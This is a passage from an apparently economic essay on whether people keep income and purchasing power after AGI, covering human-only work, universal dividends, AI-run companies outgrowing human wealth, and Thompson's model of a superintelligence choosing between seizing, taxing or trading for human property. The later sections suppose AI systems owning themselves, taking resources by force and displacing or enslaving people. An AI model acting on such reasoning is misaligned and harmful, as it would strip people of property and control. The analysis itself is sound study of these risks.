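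Noah Smith largely agrees about the danger. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they lost out when land and human effort became more valuable in other uses. He thinks AI could do the same to people by bidding up the price of energy. When he republished his essay in 2026, he called for some limit on the land and energy that data centres use. So he and Barnett disagree less about comparative advantage than about whether computing power will hit its own limits before it competes with people for food and fuel.

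### Work that only people can do

Restrepo expects some jobs to survive because nobody bothers to automate them. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, he thinks most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to replace. But pay in these jobs has to stay below the cost of using AI, or somebody would automate them.

Customers may also want some work done by a person simply because she is human. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, suggests that the "relational sector" might stay scarce. Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI equal to a team of the world's best. This argument seems more persuasive for therapy than for a school play. If people become very rich, they might pay a great deal for a live band or a haircut from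 a person. But an AI-run company has no obvious reason to want either, so this work will pay well only if people still have plenty of money.

Drago and Laine hope that Hayek's local knowledge will keep people valuable. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, describe markets as superintelligent systems that work because different people know different things. They propose AI models trained on one person's knowledge and loyal to that person, so that she can sell what she knows instead of handing it to a central system. (They were planning to build such models themselves.)

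In Restrepo's terms, they are betting that no amount of computing power can replace some kinds of human knowledge. If this knowledge were also a bottleneck, its owners would become richer as the economy grew. But an AI that helps someone every day may learn what she knows. Her local knowledge would then protect her income only until the AI had learned it, unless she owned the AI.

### Living on dividends

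People might not need wages. Restrepo suggests that governments could tax the owners of computing power to pay everyone a universal income, or treat computing power as a public resource and share out the returns.

Much of price feedback would survive if people lived on dividends or government payments instead of wages. A baker can't tell which of these a customer's $4 came from, and he loses it if she goes to his rival. Retired people already live largely on savings and pensions, and companies compete for their business. Food banks bid sensibly for cereal with shares they had been given. Equal payments could even make markets serve people better than they do now, because poor people's wants would count for more.

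But a dividend, unlike a job, doesn't give people anything to withhold. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in an AGI economy nobody would miss us. Pensioners can't strike either, but they can vote, and the workers who support them expect to retire one day. If almost nobody worked, people would depend on courts to enforce their rights as shareholders or on governments to keep making payments. Those governments would get their revenue from AI companies and might need little from their citizens except votes.

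Drago and Laine think large-scale redistribution is unlikely. A country that spent its AI revenue on a universal income might fall behind one that spent it on more AI. Countries would also find it hard to extend such payments to foreigners, so people in places without AI companies could get nothing. *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, concludes that large reductions in inequality came from total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics. Those reductions mostly took wealth from people who already had it. Giving everyone shares in computing power before most wages disappear might be easier, because workers would still have something to bargain with.

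Even secure property might not keep purchasing power in human hands. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, and Noah Smith worries that AI will demand ownership of its own means of production. Suppose people own half of all wealth and AI-run companies with no human owners hold the other half. Both earn 10% a year, but people spend their returns on living expenses while the companies reinvest theirs. After 30 years, the companies' wealth has grown more than seventeenfold and people own about 5% of the total, though nobody has stolen anything from them. To keep their half, people would have to reinvest all their returns too, which would leave them nothing to live on.

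People would have as many dollars as before, and might be comfortable if goods had become cheaper. But companies' bids would largely determine the price of land. If a family could pay $2,000 a year for a field to grow food and a company could pay $20,000 to put computers on it, the company would get the field. A law allowing only people to own companies would help, though owners might still lose control in practice if AI managers made decisions too quickly and on too large a scale for anyone to check.

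### Would a stronger AI keep trading?

All of this assumes that AI respects property. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Henry Thompson (2025) asks what would happen if it didn't. He imagines an AI that cares nothing for people and wants zinc to make paperclips, but people own the zinc. If a government can punish theft severely enough and is willing to bear the cost, the AI will buy the zinc. Thompson then supposes there is no such government and looks for other protections.

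If people can flee to the territory of a rival AI, each AI has a reason to take less, because people who leave take their future production with them. If there is nowhere to go, a patient AI still does better by leaving people enough to keep them working. Suppose it can seize 100 tonnes this year, after which discouraged people produce only 10 tonnes a year for it to take. Or it can take 40 tonnes every year. Thompson's condition for choosing the steady tax is

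δ × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40

where δ is how much the AI values a tonne next year compared with a tonne now. So the AI prefers the tax if δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

An AI might trade even if it will have only one chance to take anything. People could refuse to produce more zinc than they need until the AI pays in advance, since it can't steal what doesn't exist yet. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

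Avoiding the worst outcome is a low standard, since Thompson accepts that a patient AI might enslave people and give them healthcare and education only because healthy, educated slaves produce more. His argument also depends on people producing something that the AI can't get more efficiently without them. If the AI could use the same land and energy to make 60 tonnes a year with its own machines, it would gain more by pushing people aside than by taxing them 40 tonnes a year, and the more patient it was, the more it would gain.

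Thompson expects the AI to want zinc from people because of comparative advantage, since the AI's own computing power would have better uses. That argument fails if people take up land or energy the AI could use more productively. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann hope for voluntary cooperation, which has the same weakness, because an AI has no reason to make people an offer unless it wants something from them.

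Thompson suggests that if an AI doesn't need anything people own or make, they could pay it to limit the harm it does them, as neighbours might pay a noisy bar to close early. But the bar's owner accepts the money because he can spend it on things other people make, and this AI wouldn't want any of those things.
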